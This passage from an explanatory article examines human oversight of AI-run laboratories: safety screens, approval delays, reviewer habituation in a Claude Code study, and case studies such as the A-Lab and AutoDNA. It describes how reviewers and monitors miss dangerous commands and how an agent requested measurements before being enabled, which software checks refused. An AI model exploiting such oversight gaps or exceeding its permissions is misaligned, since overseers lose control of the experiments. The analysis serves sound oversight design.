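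The safety theorem of 2026 doesn't help here, because it doesn't cover honest mistakes. An ideal predictor would give the best estimate the evidence allows, but the evidence may include no sign of the hazard.

One remedy is to approach the distant run in steps. Suppose a run halfway there, with a predicted rise of 30 ± 8, would give 2.04 bits with a 0.009% chance of exceeding the limit. If its result narrowed the distant prediction to 40 ± 8, the distant run's chance of exceeding the limit would fall from 16% to 0.6%. Safe Bayesian optimisation does this systematically. It models the unknown safety limit along with the quantity of interest, and runs only experiments that are very likely to stay within the limit. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* notes that such methods are well studied in optimisation and active learning, but methods for enforcing changing limits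 in sequential experimental design are largely underexplored.

Working in steps is slower, and it assumes that danger grows gradually. Some reactions speed up as they get hotter, and past a certain point they produce heat faster than the cooling can remove it. A run just below that point may look normal, so the next small step can cause an accident.

### False alarms and the safety officer

The last layer is a safety officer, who can refuse a run for reasons no program has recorded, such as a broken fume hood or a school visit that afternoon. The officer usually sees the proposals the other layers have flagged, most of which will be harmless when hazards are rare.

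Suppose a selector makes 10,000 proposals, 10 of them hazardous, and a screen catches 95% of the hazardous ones but wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. On average, the screen raises 9.5 true alarms and about 200 false ones, so about 4.5% of its alarms are real. A proposal that passes has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being hazardous, compared with 1 in 1,000 before screening.

A second screen with the same error rates can reduce either kind of mistake, but not both. The figures in the table are for two screens whose errors are independent.

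| Rule | Hazards caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 9.5 | 200 | 4.5% |
| Flag only if both screens object | 9.0 | 4 | 69% |
| Flag if either screen objects | 9.98 | 396 | 2.5% |

Independence is a strong assumption. If both screens are language models that were trained on the same safety manuals, they may miss the same hazards, and the last rule would then catch little more than 9.5. A heat calculation and a language model are more likely to make different mistakes.

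The officer makes mistakes too, and may dismiss a real alarm after seeing 20 harmless ones in a row. If the officer dismisses one real alarm in ten, the laboratory stops about 8.6 hazards instead of 9.5. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expects the new DNA policy to give institutions' biosafety officers much more work. Each alarm should therefore come with its reason, such as the interpretation of the rule that the proposal might violate, so that the officer doesn't have to work it out again.

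Spot checks of the proposals that passed are a poor use of the officer's time. Those 9,791 proposals contain half a hazard on average, so checking 100 at random would find one about once in 200 attempts. It would be better to send the officer every run that lies well outside the range of earlier ones, whatever the guardrail's estimate. That rule would have stopped the distant run that the overconfident model passed with an estimated risk of 3 in 100,000.

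## Human approval and what it costs in speed

A safety officer can refuse a run only after seeing the proposal, and the reactor may stand idle while the proposal waits for review. A laboratory can measure both how long approval takes and how often the officer's decisions are wrong.

### The price of a wait

Suppose an experiment takes 2 hours, including the choice of the next one, and the laboratory runs day and night. It completes 84 experiments a week. If every proposal waits 14 hours for approval, each experiment takes 16 hours and the laboratory completes about 10 a week. If people approve a range of conditions beforehand, and only the 5% of proposals outside it wait 14 hours for review, the average experiment takes 2 + 0.05 × 14 = 2.7 hours and the laboratory completes about 62 a week.

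A proposal can wait 14 hours even when the reviewer is prompt. If somebody answers instantly from nine to five on weekdays, a proposal that arrives at a random time still waits about 15 hours on average, and the weekend accounts for four fifths of that. A laboratory that timed its runs to suit those hours could start one at nine, eleven, one, three and five each weekday, or 25 a week.

The laboratory could complete fewer than 62 runs a week, because selectors often favour runs far from earlier ones. More than 5% may then fall outside the range, and at 30% the laboratory completes only 27 a week. It could also complete more than 62, because the reactor can keep running while a proposal waits for approval. If the selector fills the time with its best proposals from inside the range, the laboratory is back to 84 runs a week, although the selector chooses some of them without the result of its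 top-ranked proposal.

### Four places to put a person

The table uses the same 2-hour experiment and 14-hour wait. The batches contain eight runs, which one reactor does in turn.

| Form of approval | Runs a week | Reviews a week | What the person can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each experiment | 10 | 10 | Any run |
| Batches of eight | 45 | 5 or 6 | Any run, but without seeing results from the same batch |
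| A range in advance, 5% outside it | 62 | 3 | Runs outside the range |
| A right to interrupt | 84 | 0 | Whatever somebody notices in time |

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of advance approval on a real instrument at the University of Toronto. A language-model agent chose which of 28 small reactions to analyse next, and each analysis took about 15 minutes. The researcher approved the goal, the method, the permitted samples and a maximum number of measurements once, then switched the agent on. The agent submitted 13 samples during the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, which lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes. With a 14-hour wait for each sample, the same work would have taken nearly eight days.

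Software checks refused or deferred 12 of the agent's requests, including one to start measuring before the researcher had enabled it. The weak point was a change by the researcher that skipped the approval step. About 20 minutes after approving the limits, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the maximum from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved plan, so the change went straight into the record.

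A right to interrupt doesn't slow the experiments, but it protects only against problems that somebody notices. A person who checks once a day will find that 12 runs have already happened. Liu and colleagues gave the researcher an emergency stop but never tested it in physical operation. People seem to use the right to interrupt when they have it. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve fewer individual steps but interrupt it more often.

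### What batches lose

A chemist who approves experiments in a batch makes only one decision for a whole night's work, but the later runs can't use the earlier results. Suppose the catalyst fails above some temperature between 300 and 460 degrees, and the chemist wants to know that limit to within 10 degrees. The limit is equally likely to be in any of 16 bands. A run at any temperature shows reliably whether the limit is higher or lower.

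| Plan | Runs | Approvals | Hours with one reactor | Hours with a reactor for every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, each approved | 4 | 4 | 64 | 64 |
| Two batches of three | 6 | 2 | 40 | 32 |
| One batch of 15 | 15 | 1 | 44 | 16 |
| Range approved once, then one at a time | 4 | 1 | 22 | 22 |

The chemist can halve the possibilities with every run by running one experiment at a time. A single batch has to include every boundary between bands, so it takes nearly four times as many runs, but it is still the fastest plan if there are enough reactors. *Budgeted Batch Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Batch Sizes* (2017) gives wet-laboratory work as a natural use for batches, since testing one design can take as long as testing many.

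If the selector fills a batch with the experiments that have the highest individual scores, the batch gives less information than it could. The best single run, at 380 degrees, gives 1 bit, and the next best, at 370, gives 0.99. Together they give only 1.27 bits, because they test almost the same thing. Runs at 350 and 410 give 0.90 bits each but 1.58 together. Choosing the second run after seeing the result of the first would give 2 bits in total.

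Batch design is meant to recover this loss. The review *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) describes several methods for finding the best material. A program can score the whole batch jointly, as in the example. It can also draw several possible versions of the unknown curve from its current probabilities and pick the best experiment for each. *Batch Bayesian Optimization via Local Penalization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that needs less computation. It picks experiments one at a time and lowers the scores of candidates close to those already chosen. The program in *Dynamic Batch Bayesian Optimization* (2011) varies the batch size and groups only experiments whose results would hardly affect one another.

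The same 2011 paper reports that batches generally do worse than single choices, especially when the total number of experiments is small. *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization* (2019) found almost no loss on a simulated robot task, even with batches of 64. But every run in that test had at least 6,400 trials available, so a laboratory that can run only twenty should expect results closer to the 2011 finding.

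### Experts who helped and experts who didn't

A reviewer might also make up for the delay by choosing better experiments. *Intuition-Enabled Machine Learning Beats the Competition* (Duros, Grizou and colleagues, 2019) tested this on the crystallisation of a large molybdenum compound. In each of ten rounds, an algorithm listed 20 experiments, a chemist picked 10, and a robot ran them. A model trained on the data then predicted whether crystals would form.

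The teams' data gave an accuracy of 75.6%, compared with 71.8% for the algorithm alone and 66.3% for chemists alone. The starting data had already given 66.5%, so by this measure chemists working alone gained nothing from 100 experiments. There were only three runs with teams, and two each with the algorithm alone and chemists alone. Nobody tested picking ten experiments at random from the same lists of 20, so it is hard to say how much of the teams' gain came from chemical intuition.

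Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023), in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, used a simulated game to measure the cost of finding settings that etch a deep, narrow hole into a chip. Each recipe tested cost $1,000, and each batch added another $1,000. The best engineer, who had more than seven years' experience, reached the target for $105,000. Three algorithms that started with no prior knowledge of the process beat that figure in only 13 of 300 attempts.

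The researchers then had the engineer start the search and hand it over to an algorithm, along with a narrower range of settings to explore. With the best algorithm and the best time for the handover, the median cost was $52,000. This halved the total, even though the algorithm submitted one recipe at a time at $2,000 each, while a batch of four costs $1,250 per recipe.

The timing of the handover mattered a great deal. After the earliest handover, the algorithms beat the engineer in only 20% to 43% of attempts. When the handover came late, the cost rose again because the engineer had spent money on poor recipes during the final adjustments. Kanarik and colleagues found the best moment by trying five handover points, which a real project couldn't do. They leave open how to recognise that moment in advance.

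Expert knowledge can also make the search worse. *When Less is More* (Weichert, Ernis and colleagues, 2025) describes an industrial project to develop new compounds in which adding historical data and expert knowledge made the optimisation worse. They conclude that extra knowledge helps only if it doesn't complicate the goal. In *LLM-Assisted Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026), four language models used written expert knowledge to choose experiments. Full and accurate knowledge improved the search with all four. Knowledge that was accurate but coarse and incomplete made the search about 20% worse than the ordinary algorithm, and so did knowledge that the researchers had deliberately reversed.

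Experts can sometimes be wrong without hurting the search. *Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge* (2022) simulated experts who compared pairs of options. Experts who were right half the time, the same as guessing, slowed the search. With experts who were right at least 60% of the time, the final result was as good as the algorithm's alone or better. *HypBO* (2023) replayed a search by a mobile robot chemist and added the hypotheses its team had held in 2019. The search improved modestly even though some of those hypotheses were wrong.

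Some designs collect this expertise without pausing experiments for human approval. In *BO-Muse* (2023), the person and the algorithm each propose one experiment per round, and the laboratory runs both. The procedure in *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) replaces the algorithm's proposal with the person's only when a set criterion is met. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *New system combines human, artificial intelligence to improve experimentation* describes a system in which researchers vote on early observations to steer what the instrument measures next. These designs don't provide a safety check, because the person adds suggestions and may never look at the run that goes wrong.

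### What reviewers miss

The largest measurement of reviewer error comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who approved or refused an AI's commands as they worked. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused it early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which looks like habituation. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

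Habituation can't explain why about 83% missed the command early on. The testers were in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake, and they may have assumed that the AI knew what it was doing. Anthropic was also arguing for its own automatic check. A chemist who sees ten proposals a week and will be standing near the reactor might do much better.

The study also suggests that a tired reviewer adds little to a good automatic check. The check missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those. Adding the testers' review would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

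Deference to the machine is harder to measure than habituation, because a reviewer who agrees with a good selector gives the same answers as one who accepts its choices without thinking. A laboratory can tell them apart by sometimes shuffling the ranked list and hiding the scores. If reviewers still take the first item, they are choosing by position. The laboratory can also occasionally include a proposal with a known fault, blocked from running, and count how many of these the reviewers approve.

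Some proposals are too strange for a reviewer to judge. In the chip game, engineers changed only one or two settings in 95% of their recipes so that they could explain each result. The algorithms changed many at once, with no explanation. A reviewer may reject such a recipe because it looks odd, or approve it because nothing in it is obviously wrong. Kanarik and colleagues expect engineers to need some restraint, since stepping in can raise the cost.

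Reading 84 proposals a week at 20 minutes each takes 28 hours, most of a full-time job. One way to reduce the load is to offer a few distinct options at a time. *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (2024) does this on the grounds that people are good at choosing between separate alternatives, and reports better performance across a range of expert ability.

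### When review is the bottleneck

The same 14-hour wait can be crippling or trivial, depending on the experiment.

| Experiment | Time without review | Time with a 14-hour wait | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical analysis | 15 minutes | 14.25 hours | 57 times |
| Reactor run | 2 hours | 16 hours | 8 times |
| Crystals that grow overnight | 24 hours | 38 hours | 1.6 times |
| Two-week cell culture | 336 hours | 350 hours | 1.04 times |

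Even the third row overstates the delay. In the crystallisation study, the robot ran ten experiments a day and the crystals grew overnight, so a chemist who picked the next ten in the morning would delay the work only by the time it took to choose them. Hur and Lee (2026), in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, argue that physical experiments now limit the speed of AI-driven science in general, though their paper is a proposal without results. The software's reasoning usually takes a small part of the total time. In Liu and colleagues' simulated campaigns of 8 to 24 measurements, the agent spent 10 to 24 minutes reasoning in total, while the measurements would have taken 2 to 6 hours.

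Breakdowns can slow a lab as much as review does. If a robot jams once every 24 hours of running and waits 8 hours for someone to fix it, the 84 experiments a week fall to 63, about the same as when people review 5% of proposals. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that at the A-Lab in Berkeley a jammed rack, a spill or an empty container stops the work until a graduate student, sometimes woken by the alert, logs in remotely and tries to fix the problem.

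In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) let people steer a robot arm using a 3D mouse and a camera on its wrist. Operators finished a halted transfer, replaced a missing vial holder and picked up a dropped vial. The faults were staged, the user studies were small, and the paper doesn't measure how much running time a laboratory would recover. Still, a laboratory that stops every night may gain more from having a person on call for repairs than from a quicker reviewer.

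### Where a person adds most

The choice of allowed experiments has the best evidence for a person's contribution of the eight decisions. In the chip game, the engineer's range made a random recipe 90 times as likely to meet the target, raising the chance from 0.003% to 0.27%. The decision also requires only one wait, however many runs follow. People may also take it more seriously than approvals of single steps. Anthropic found that users of its programming agent rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of its requests to take a single step. Some of the rejected plans were surely matters of taste, but the rejections show that users were reading the plans.

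Human input may help just as much in settling the hypotheses, since an expert who thinks of the carbon film prevents the same mistake in every later run, but these studies didn't measure that. A person probably adds least by approving each routine run, or by choosing the next experiment late in a search, when the engineer's recipes only added cost.

The limits a person sets also affect how the software searches within them. When Liu and colleagues replayed their data with a small budget, the agent typically found the best reaction at about its seventh measurement. With enough budget to measure all 28 reactions, it worked through them in order and reached the best one at the 21st. The larger budget was tested in a single run, so the result may be chance, but it's a reason to state the goal along with the budget.

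The limits also need protection after approval. Liu and colleagues' checks cover what reaches the instrument but don't assess chemical hazards, so somebody still has to judge whether everything inside the range is safe. If anyone can then widen the range by editing a record, the laboratory could run experiments that nobody has judged safe. Requiring a second person to approve any change would add one more wait.

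## How much autonomy working laboratories have used

Some laboratories avoid most of these waits because people approve a whole campaign at the start. Software then picks each run, robots carry it out, and the result guides the next choice, sometimes for weeks. Researchers call these self-driving laboratories, although people still do much of the work.

Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that runs robotic biology laboratories, sets out six levels of laboratory autonomy in *What is an autonomous lab?*, modeled partly on the levels for self-driving cars. It distinguishes automation from autonomy by the kind of instruction the equipment accepts. An automated laboratory needs a command for each pipette movement, while an autonomous one would accept a request to measure how an enzyme behaves across a range of conditions.

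A single level can't show which of the eight decisions the software makes, though. A laboratory where software picks every run and a person reads every result might get the same level as one where a person picks the runs and software reads the results, but the two would go wrong in different ways.

### Adam, Eve and the Chalmers yeast laboratory

Ross King's group in Wales built Adam, which *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* describes as the first machine to generate hypotheses about what yeast genes do and then test them itself. An early version identified missing genes from growth tests in 2004. By 2009 Adam was proposing which genes make certain yeast enzymes that biologists knew only from the reactions they speed up. People then repeated tests by hand and confirmed its conclusions. This check mattered because something like a contaminated growth medium could have skewed the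 results of all Adam's runs in the same way.

Eve followed in 2015 and looked for drugs. It used statistics and machine learning to decide which compounds in a library to test first, rather than testing every one. It found that an anticancer compound might be active against malaria. Skipping compounds saves money but risks missing a good one. If a test costs $1 and missing a useful compound would cost $1,000, only compounds with more than a 0.1% chance of being useful are worth testing.

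King is also the senior author of the 2026 study from Chalmers. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*, the software searched about 60,000 recorded relationships about yeast and produced 735 logic programs (sets of rules). Combining these programs with measurements of the chemicals inside cells gave 1,933 candidate hypotheses about 16 amino acids. Researchers picked five of the amino acids to test. A language model helped design the experiments and wrote instructions for the robots, and people moved the sample plates between machines.

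Several predictions failed. Arginine didn't rescue yeast from lithium, and the results for glutamate and formic acid didn't support the mechanism the software had predicted. The researchers then fed the measurements from the second failure into a regression model to rank other compounds that might explain resistance to the acid. The model identified aminoadipate as a candidate, and in the next experiment growth improved by about 7% for each extra millimole per litre of aminoadipate. The same laboratory ran this confirming experiment.

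The records also made one run unnecessary. The software proposed that proline affects resistance to formic acid, but measurements from earlier experiments that used proline as a control contradicted the idea. Avoiding a run this way doesn't require a robot.

### The Liverpool mobile chemist

In 2020, Andrew Cooper's group at the University of Liverpool used a wheeled robot to search for a mixture that makes more hydrogen from water under light. The robot moved between instruments in a chemistry laboratory much as a person would. People chose ten variables, mostly the amounts of different ingredients, and Bayesian optimisation picked each batch of mixtures. In eight days the robot ran 688 experiments and found a mixture six times as active as the starting ones.

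Even with only three settings for each variable, there would be 59,049 possible mixtures, so the robot tested a small fraction of what it could have made. The factor of six compares the last mixture with the first ones, so it doesn't show how much the algorithm contributed. Testing 688 random mixtures would probably have improved on the starting point too.

In 2026 the university announced another mobile robot in *Meet the indefatigable mobile robotic process chemist!* It works on process chemistry, a late stage in developing drugs and farm chemicals, where much of the work is laborious and the target is already known.

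### The A-Lab

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, heats mixed powders in furnaces to make solids such as oxides and phosphates. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes 17 days of continuous work there.

People set the laboratory's goal by giving it a list of 57 target compounds. A program had searched a database of computed materials for ones that should be stable, excluding any that contained radioactive, toxic or very rare elements. The team then cut the remaining 146 candidates to 57 by keeping those with readily available ingredients.

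For each target, a model trained on 33,343 published procedures proposed up to five recipes. Robots mixed and heated the powders, ground the product and recorded its X-ray diffraction pattern, whose peaks depend on how the atoms are arranged. Software then estimated what the sample contained. A recipe counted as a success if the target made up more than half of the product.

If those recipes failed, a second program chose new ones. It was based on the assumptions that powders react two at a time, and that a recipe stalls when an early reaction forms a compound so stable that little energy remains to drive the last step. For one calcium iron phosphate, the first recipe formed two intermediate compounds that left only 8 millielectronvolts per atom to drive that step. The program switched to a route that left 77, and the yield rose by about 70%. It also recorded the 88 pair reactions found in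 the experiments, so it could sometimes infer a recipe's result without running it. For some targets, this removed up to 80% of the possible recipes.

This is close to having a separate predictor and selector. The energies come mostly from a database of calculations, and an inspector could read the rule that uses them.

The A-Lab tried 353 recipes, of which 30% produced their target, and made 36 of the 57 compounds. Thirty of the 36 came from the published recipes and six from the second program. Another 17 targets never formed. Eleven of these needed slow reactions that hotter or longer heating might have completed, but the program couldn't choose those options. Two more targets formed when people reground failed samples and heated them further. No selection program could have chosen this step because it wasn't on the list of allowed experiments.

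People also loaded powders, cleaned sample holders and dealt with faults, which occurred at an average rate of 3.9% over a year and a half. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, warns that contamination, swapped samples and other silent failures in biology can produce normal-looking results.

#### Were the materials new?

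The paper first appeared as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* and claimed 41 novel compounds from 58 targets. Outside researchers then questioned whether the compounds were novel and whether they had been correctly identified.

According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), Leeman and colleagues doubted that the automated fitting of diffraction patterns was reliable and objected that the team had neglected disorder. In a disordered crystal, two metals may share positions at random instead of each having its own set, as in an ordered crystal. The database the targets came from lists only ordered structures, so a compound could look new even though chemists had long known a disordered version of it.

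Diffraction may not settle such a case. Suppose the target and a known compound are equally likely beforehand, and the observed pattern has a probability of 0.9 if the sample is the target and 0.8 if it is the known compound. The pattern raises the probability of the target only from 0.5 to 0.53. A result from a different kind of measurement, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the same two compounds, would then raise it to 0.91. Szymanski and colleagues suggest adding electron microscopy and mass spectrometry to future laboratories for similar reasons.

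In 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues conceded part of the criticism in *Author Correction*. They said they had used "new" to mean new to the prediction platform and "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also refitted the diffraction patterns by hand and concluded that the platform had been right about 36 of the remaining 40 compounds, with the other four inconclusive. These changes lowered the success rate from 71% to 63%. Reviewers checked the reanalysis, but it used the original patterns, so it can't resolve what diffraction leaves ambiguous.

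The corrected paper supports a narrower claim, that software can find working recipes for compounds missing from its training data. It also notes earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. A program that had never seen those reports still had to find a recipe, so the experiment was a fair test of planning. Whether the compounds counted as discoveries depended on a literature search that a chemist would have to judge.

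People at the laboratory have since regularly helped interpret results. For *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), the A-Lab heated 1,035 samples. Software identified the products, and human experts then evaluated the identifications. The study left out 26 samples that the robots couldn't recover and nine with poor fits.

### Laboratories that language models direct

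OpenAI and Ginkgo gave a language model more of the work. They had GPT-5 design mixtures of many ingredients for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the machinery of cells but without living cells. In Riddle (2026), *Researchers are building AI-powered robot labs. What does this mean for science?*, Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty recalls that they used the publicly available version of GPT-5 without knowing whether its mixtures would make any protein. GPT-5 designed experiments, interpreted the results and proposed new hypotheses. A program checked that each design was properly specified before Ginkgo's robots ran it.

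*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports a 40% lower cost per gram than the best earlier result and 27% more protein per litre. If both figures compare with the same earlier mixture, the higher output alone would have cut the cost per gram by 21%, and the rest of the saving would have come from a mixture about 24% cheaper per litre.

Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports more than 36,000 different mixtures in two months, while Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) reports over 30,000 experiments in six months. Michael Jewett, whose Stanford laboratory set the earlier benchmark, called the result "a pretty big deal". His praise is not a replication, and the paper had not yet been peer reviewed in June 2026. Shetty and her co-founder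 Jason Kelly stress that people still have to supply the right questions and constraints.

#### AutoDNA

AutoDNA, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, handles a wider range of tasks. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes six language-model agents that search the literature, propose hypotheses, track reagents, plan procedures, and write and run code for the instruments. A user types a request in ordinary language.

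In one project, the agents improved a method for building DNA with enzymes. They compared two washing liquids, added a detergent and raised several concentrations, which brought the yield of each step above 98%. They then tried to shorten the reaction, but stopped when the yield fell. A later test gave an average yield of 97.7% for each unit added to the strand, comparable to what people had achieved earlier by optimising by hand. At that rate, about 83% of strands would reach eight units without a fault, but only about a quarter would reach 60.

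The longest run wrote digital data into DNA and read it back. It took 162.9 hours and 9,365 machine steps, and people only restocked the reagents. But the agents had already worked out and saved the DNA-building procedure, so they spent much of that week carrying it out. The version in *Nature*, which 中村 (2026) describes in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, reports 11,382 machine operations and error-free recovery of the data. 中村 adds that people also maintained the equipment.

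AutoDNA's result was easier to check than the A-Lab's because the decoded file could be compared directly with the original, without anyone having to interpret a pattern of peaks.

#### Short runs and failures

*Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (2026) presents SynAgent, a system meant mainly to explain the process. In 18 experiments on thin films of a battery material, SynAgent found that crystals formed abruptly above a threshold temperature and grew best between 650 and 690 °C. A fixed plan might have found that range too. Eighteen runs spaced evenly over 400 degrees would be about 24 degrees apart, so at least one would fall within the range if only temperature varied.

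Some of these systems still fail on real equipment. AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, turns a chemist's request into robot instructions. According to R&D World, the physical robot fully executed two of the five test experiments.

### Who made the decisions

The table shows how people and software divided the eight decisions in each laboratory. "In advance" means people approved a campaign or a type of request, and software then released each run. "Both" means software did most of the work within a choice people had made, or people rechecked the software's work. A few entries required a judgement, such as whether a recipe counts as a hypothesis.

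| Laboratory | Question | Hypotheses | Measure | Allowed experiments | Next experiment | Go-ahead | Running | Reading and stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | People | Software | People | People | Software | In advance | Robots | Both |
| Eve | People | Both | People | People | Software | In advance | Robots | Both |
| Liverpool, 2020 | People | People | People | People | Software | In advance | Robot | Both |
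| A-Lab, 2023 | People | Both | People | People | Software | In advance | Robots | Both |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | People | Software | People | People | Software | In advance | Robots | Mostly software |
| Chalmers | People | Software | People | People | Both | People | Both | Both |
| AutoDNA | People | Software | People | Both | Software | In advance | Robots | Software |

In every laboratory in the table, people chose the question and the measure, and software picked the next experiment, with some human selection at Chalmers. That division may have shifted at the A-Lab, where Sisson reports that people now set the direction of inquiry and decide what to test next, while an AI agent proposes the next round.

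The label "Robots" also leaves out the refilling and repairs that people do. The columns for hypotheses and for reading results are where software has taken over the most work from people, and the A-Lab's correction concerned a reading of results.

### Faster robots or better choices

A laboratory can finish a search sooner because its robots run more experiments a day or because its selector needs fewer experiments. Suppose a chemist does 5 runs a day and a robot does 50. Suppose also that the search takes 300 runs with random picks or 100 with a good selector.

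| Who runs the experiments | Random choice | Good selector |
|---|---|---|
| Chemist | 60 days | 20 days |
| Robot | 6 days | 2 days |

The robot with the selector is 30 times as fast as the chemist with random choice, and the selector accounts for a factor of three. A laboratory that measured only the first and last cells couldn't separate the selector's contribution from the robot's. Most published figures have this problem or are based on a different comparison.

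| Laboratory | Evidence about speed | Evidence about choice |
|---|---|---|
| AutoLabs | 5 to 10 times more experiments than by hand | None in that figure |
| AutoDNA | 3.6 times faster with better scheduling | Yield comparable to optimisation by hand |
| A-Lab | 353 recipes in 17 days | Second program added 6 materials to the first 30 |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | Over 36,000 mixtures | 40% cheaper than an earlier published mixture |
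| Yeast robot, 2004 | None | A third of the cost of cheapest-first, a hundredth of random |

The AutoLabs figure comes from PNNL (2026) and describes automation, regardless of what the chemist asks for. AutoDNA's factor of 3.6 comes from running two similar procedures side by side, which cut a search from 1,434.7 minutes to 398.7. This requires only a program that detects when the instruments are free, not faster robots or better experiments.

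The six extra materials made at the A-Lab are evidence that the second program helped, but it also had more attempts. The study did not test randomly chosen follow-up recipes for comparison, which would have shown how many of the six came from simply making more attempts. Sisson's estimate that the A-Lab iterates about 100 times as fast as a human researcher covers all sources of its speed, including working through the night.

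Comparisons that isolate the choice of experiments usually give smaller factors. The factor was three to six in the materials search described earlier, and the yeast robot's factor of 100 mostly reflected prices. In the crystallisation study, chemists working with an algorithm did better than experts alone. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 study of new vanadium selenites in which a model that had learned from unpublished failures chose better trials than experienced chemists did.

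A selector also makes less difference when robots can run many tests. If one random mixture in 10,000 beat the benchmark, 36,000 random mixtures would include at least one that did 97% of the time, while 100 would include one only 1% of the time. So the OpenAI and Ginkgo result may owe a lot to the number of tests. If only one in a million beat the benchmark, 36,000 random tests would succeed less than 4% of the time, so a good selector would matter more. Nobody outside the project can tell which case applies without results from random mixtures tested on the same robots.

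High throughput can even make the choice of experiments worse. The A-Lab's first model could predict a different temperature for each recipe, but the team used one average temperature per target so that all the recipes could share a furnace. That was probably a good tradeoff, but it meant the robots' schedule influenced which experiments ran.

Outside such campaigns, the total gain may be modest. According to AZoM, a person at Argonne National Laboratory's robotic laboratories names the quantity to optimise and AI chooses the next experiment. The whole system was not yet faster than a human scientist at the time of the report, although it keeps working at night.

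### The case against fully autonomous science

Wu and colleagues describe AutoDNA as working "without human intervention", and the OpenAI and Ginkgo paper credits its automated laboratory with everything from design to new hypotheses. Bisht and colleagues think such descriptions go too far. They dispute the claim that a language model with tools, memory and a built-in critic completes a whole cycle of discovery in natural science. They accept that these systems work as "co-scientists", doing some of the tasks while people do at least one of the others. They argue that the obstacles to full autonomy come from how companies train and deploy the models, so scale alone won't remove them.

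Their first objection is that researchers who rely on AI may drift towards questions with plenty of data and results that are easy to score. The critics cite a study of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics shrank by 4.63%. In the table of decisions, people chose every question, and most of the measures were quantities that an instrument or a price list supplies, such as growth, hydrogen or dollars per gram. This evidence fits the objection, but it can't show whether software would choose badly, because none of these laboratories let it choose.

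Another objection is that the models learn from published papers, which leave out failures and the practical knowledge that laboratories never write down. The vanadium study supports this, since data from failed experiments made its model useful. A self-driving laboratory can partly remedy the problem by recording its failures. The A-Lab's campaign recorded about 247 recipes that didn't work, and Chalmers stores failed predictions with successful ones. Both laboratories' selectors can use these records, but a general language model will learn from them only if somebody publishes them or puts them in the prompt.

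Bisht and colleagues also asked 12 leading models from four companies for hypotheses in two fields, and the answers converged. Good chemists with the same evidence should often agree, but convergence matters when the true explanation is missing from the list. If each model had an independent 10% chance of suggesting the carbon film, at least one of the 12 would do so 72% of the time, compared with about 10% if they all gave the same hypotheses.

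Extra roles may not help much either. In one cited study, the underlying model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the tools and structure around it for 1.5%. AutoDNA is a partial counterexample. Its programming agent wrote code that ran when it had a standard description of each instrument, but produced only outlines without one. So the structure seems to matter a good deal for operating machines, even if it does little for reasoning.

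The hardest objection to answer is that language models may not abandon a hypothesis when they should. Bisht and colleagues cite simulated discovery tasks in which the models extended known results but consistently missed signs that they should change course. Their critique dates from May 2026, and newer models may do better. The aminoadipate result is not a clear counterexample, because a regression model ranked the new candidates after researchers gave it the data. AutoDNA's agents changed a procedure when the yield was low, which is easier than giving up an explanation. None of the laboratory results so far shows a language model abandoning a well-supported theory because of its own experiment.

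### Whether any result needed a system with goals

Machines have done best at choosing and running the next experiment within limits that people set. They have also produced useful lists of hypotheses where the facts were already in a database. They have interpreted results well where success is easy to verify, as with AutoDNA's decoded file, and less well where several explanations fit the same measurement.

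In the older laboratories, the selector had a goal only in the weak sense that a program sorting a list has one. The A-Lab's rule favoured recipes with a large energy drop and stopped when the yield reached 50% or the recipes ran out. Liverpool's algorithm ranked mixtures by predicted hydrogen output. Neither could extend its budget or alter its instruments, and a predictor that only supplied probabilities could have done the forecasting for both.

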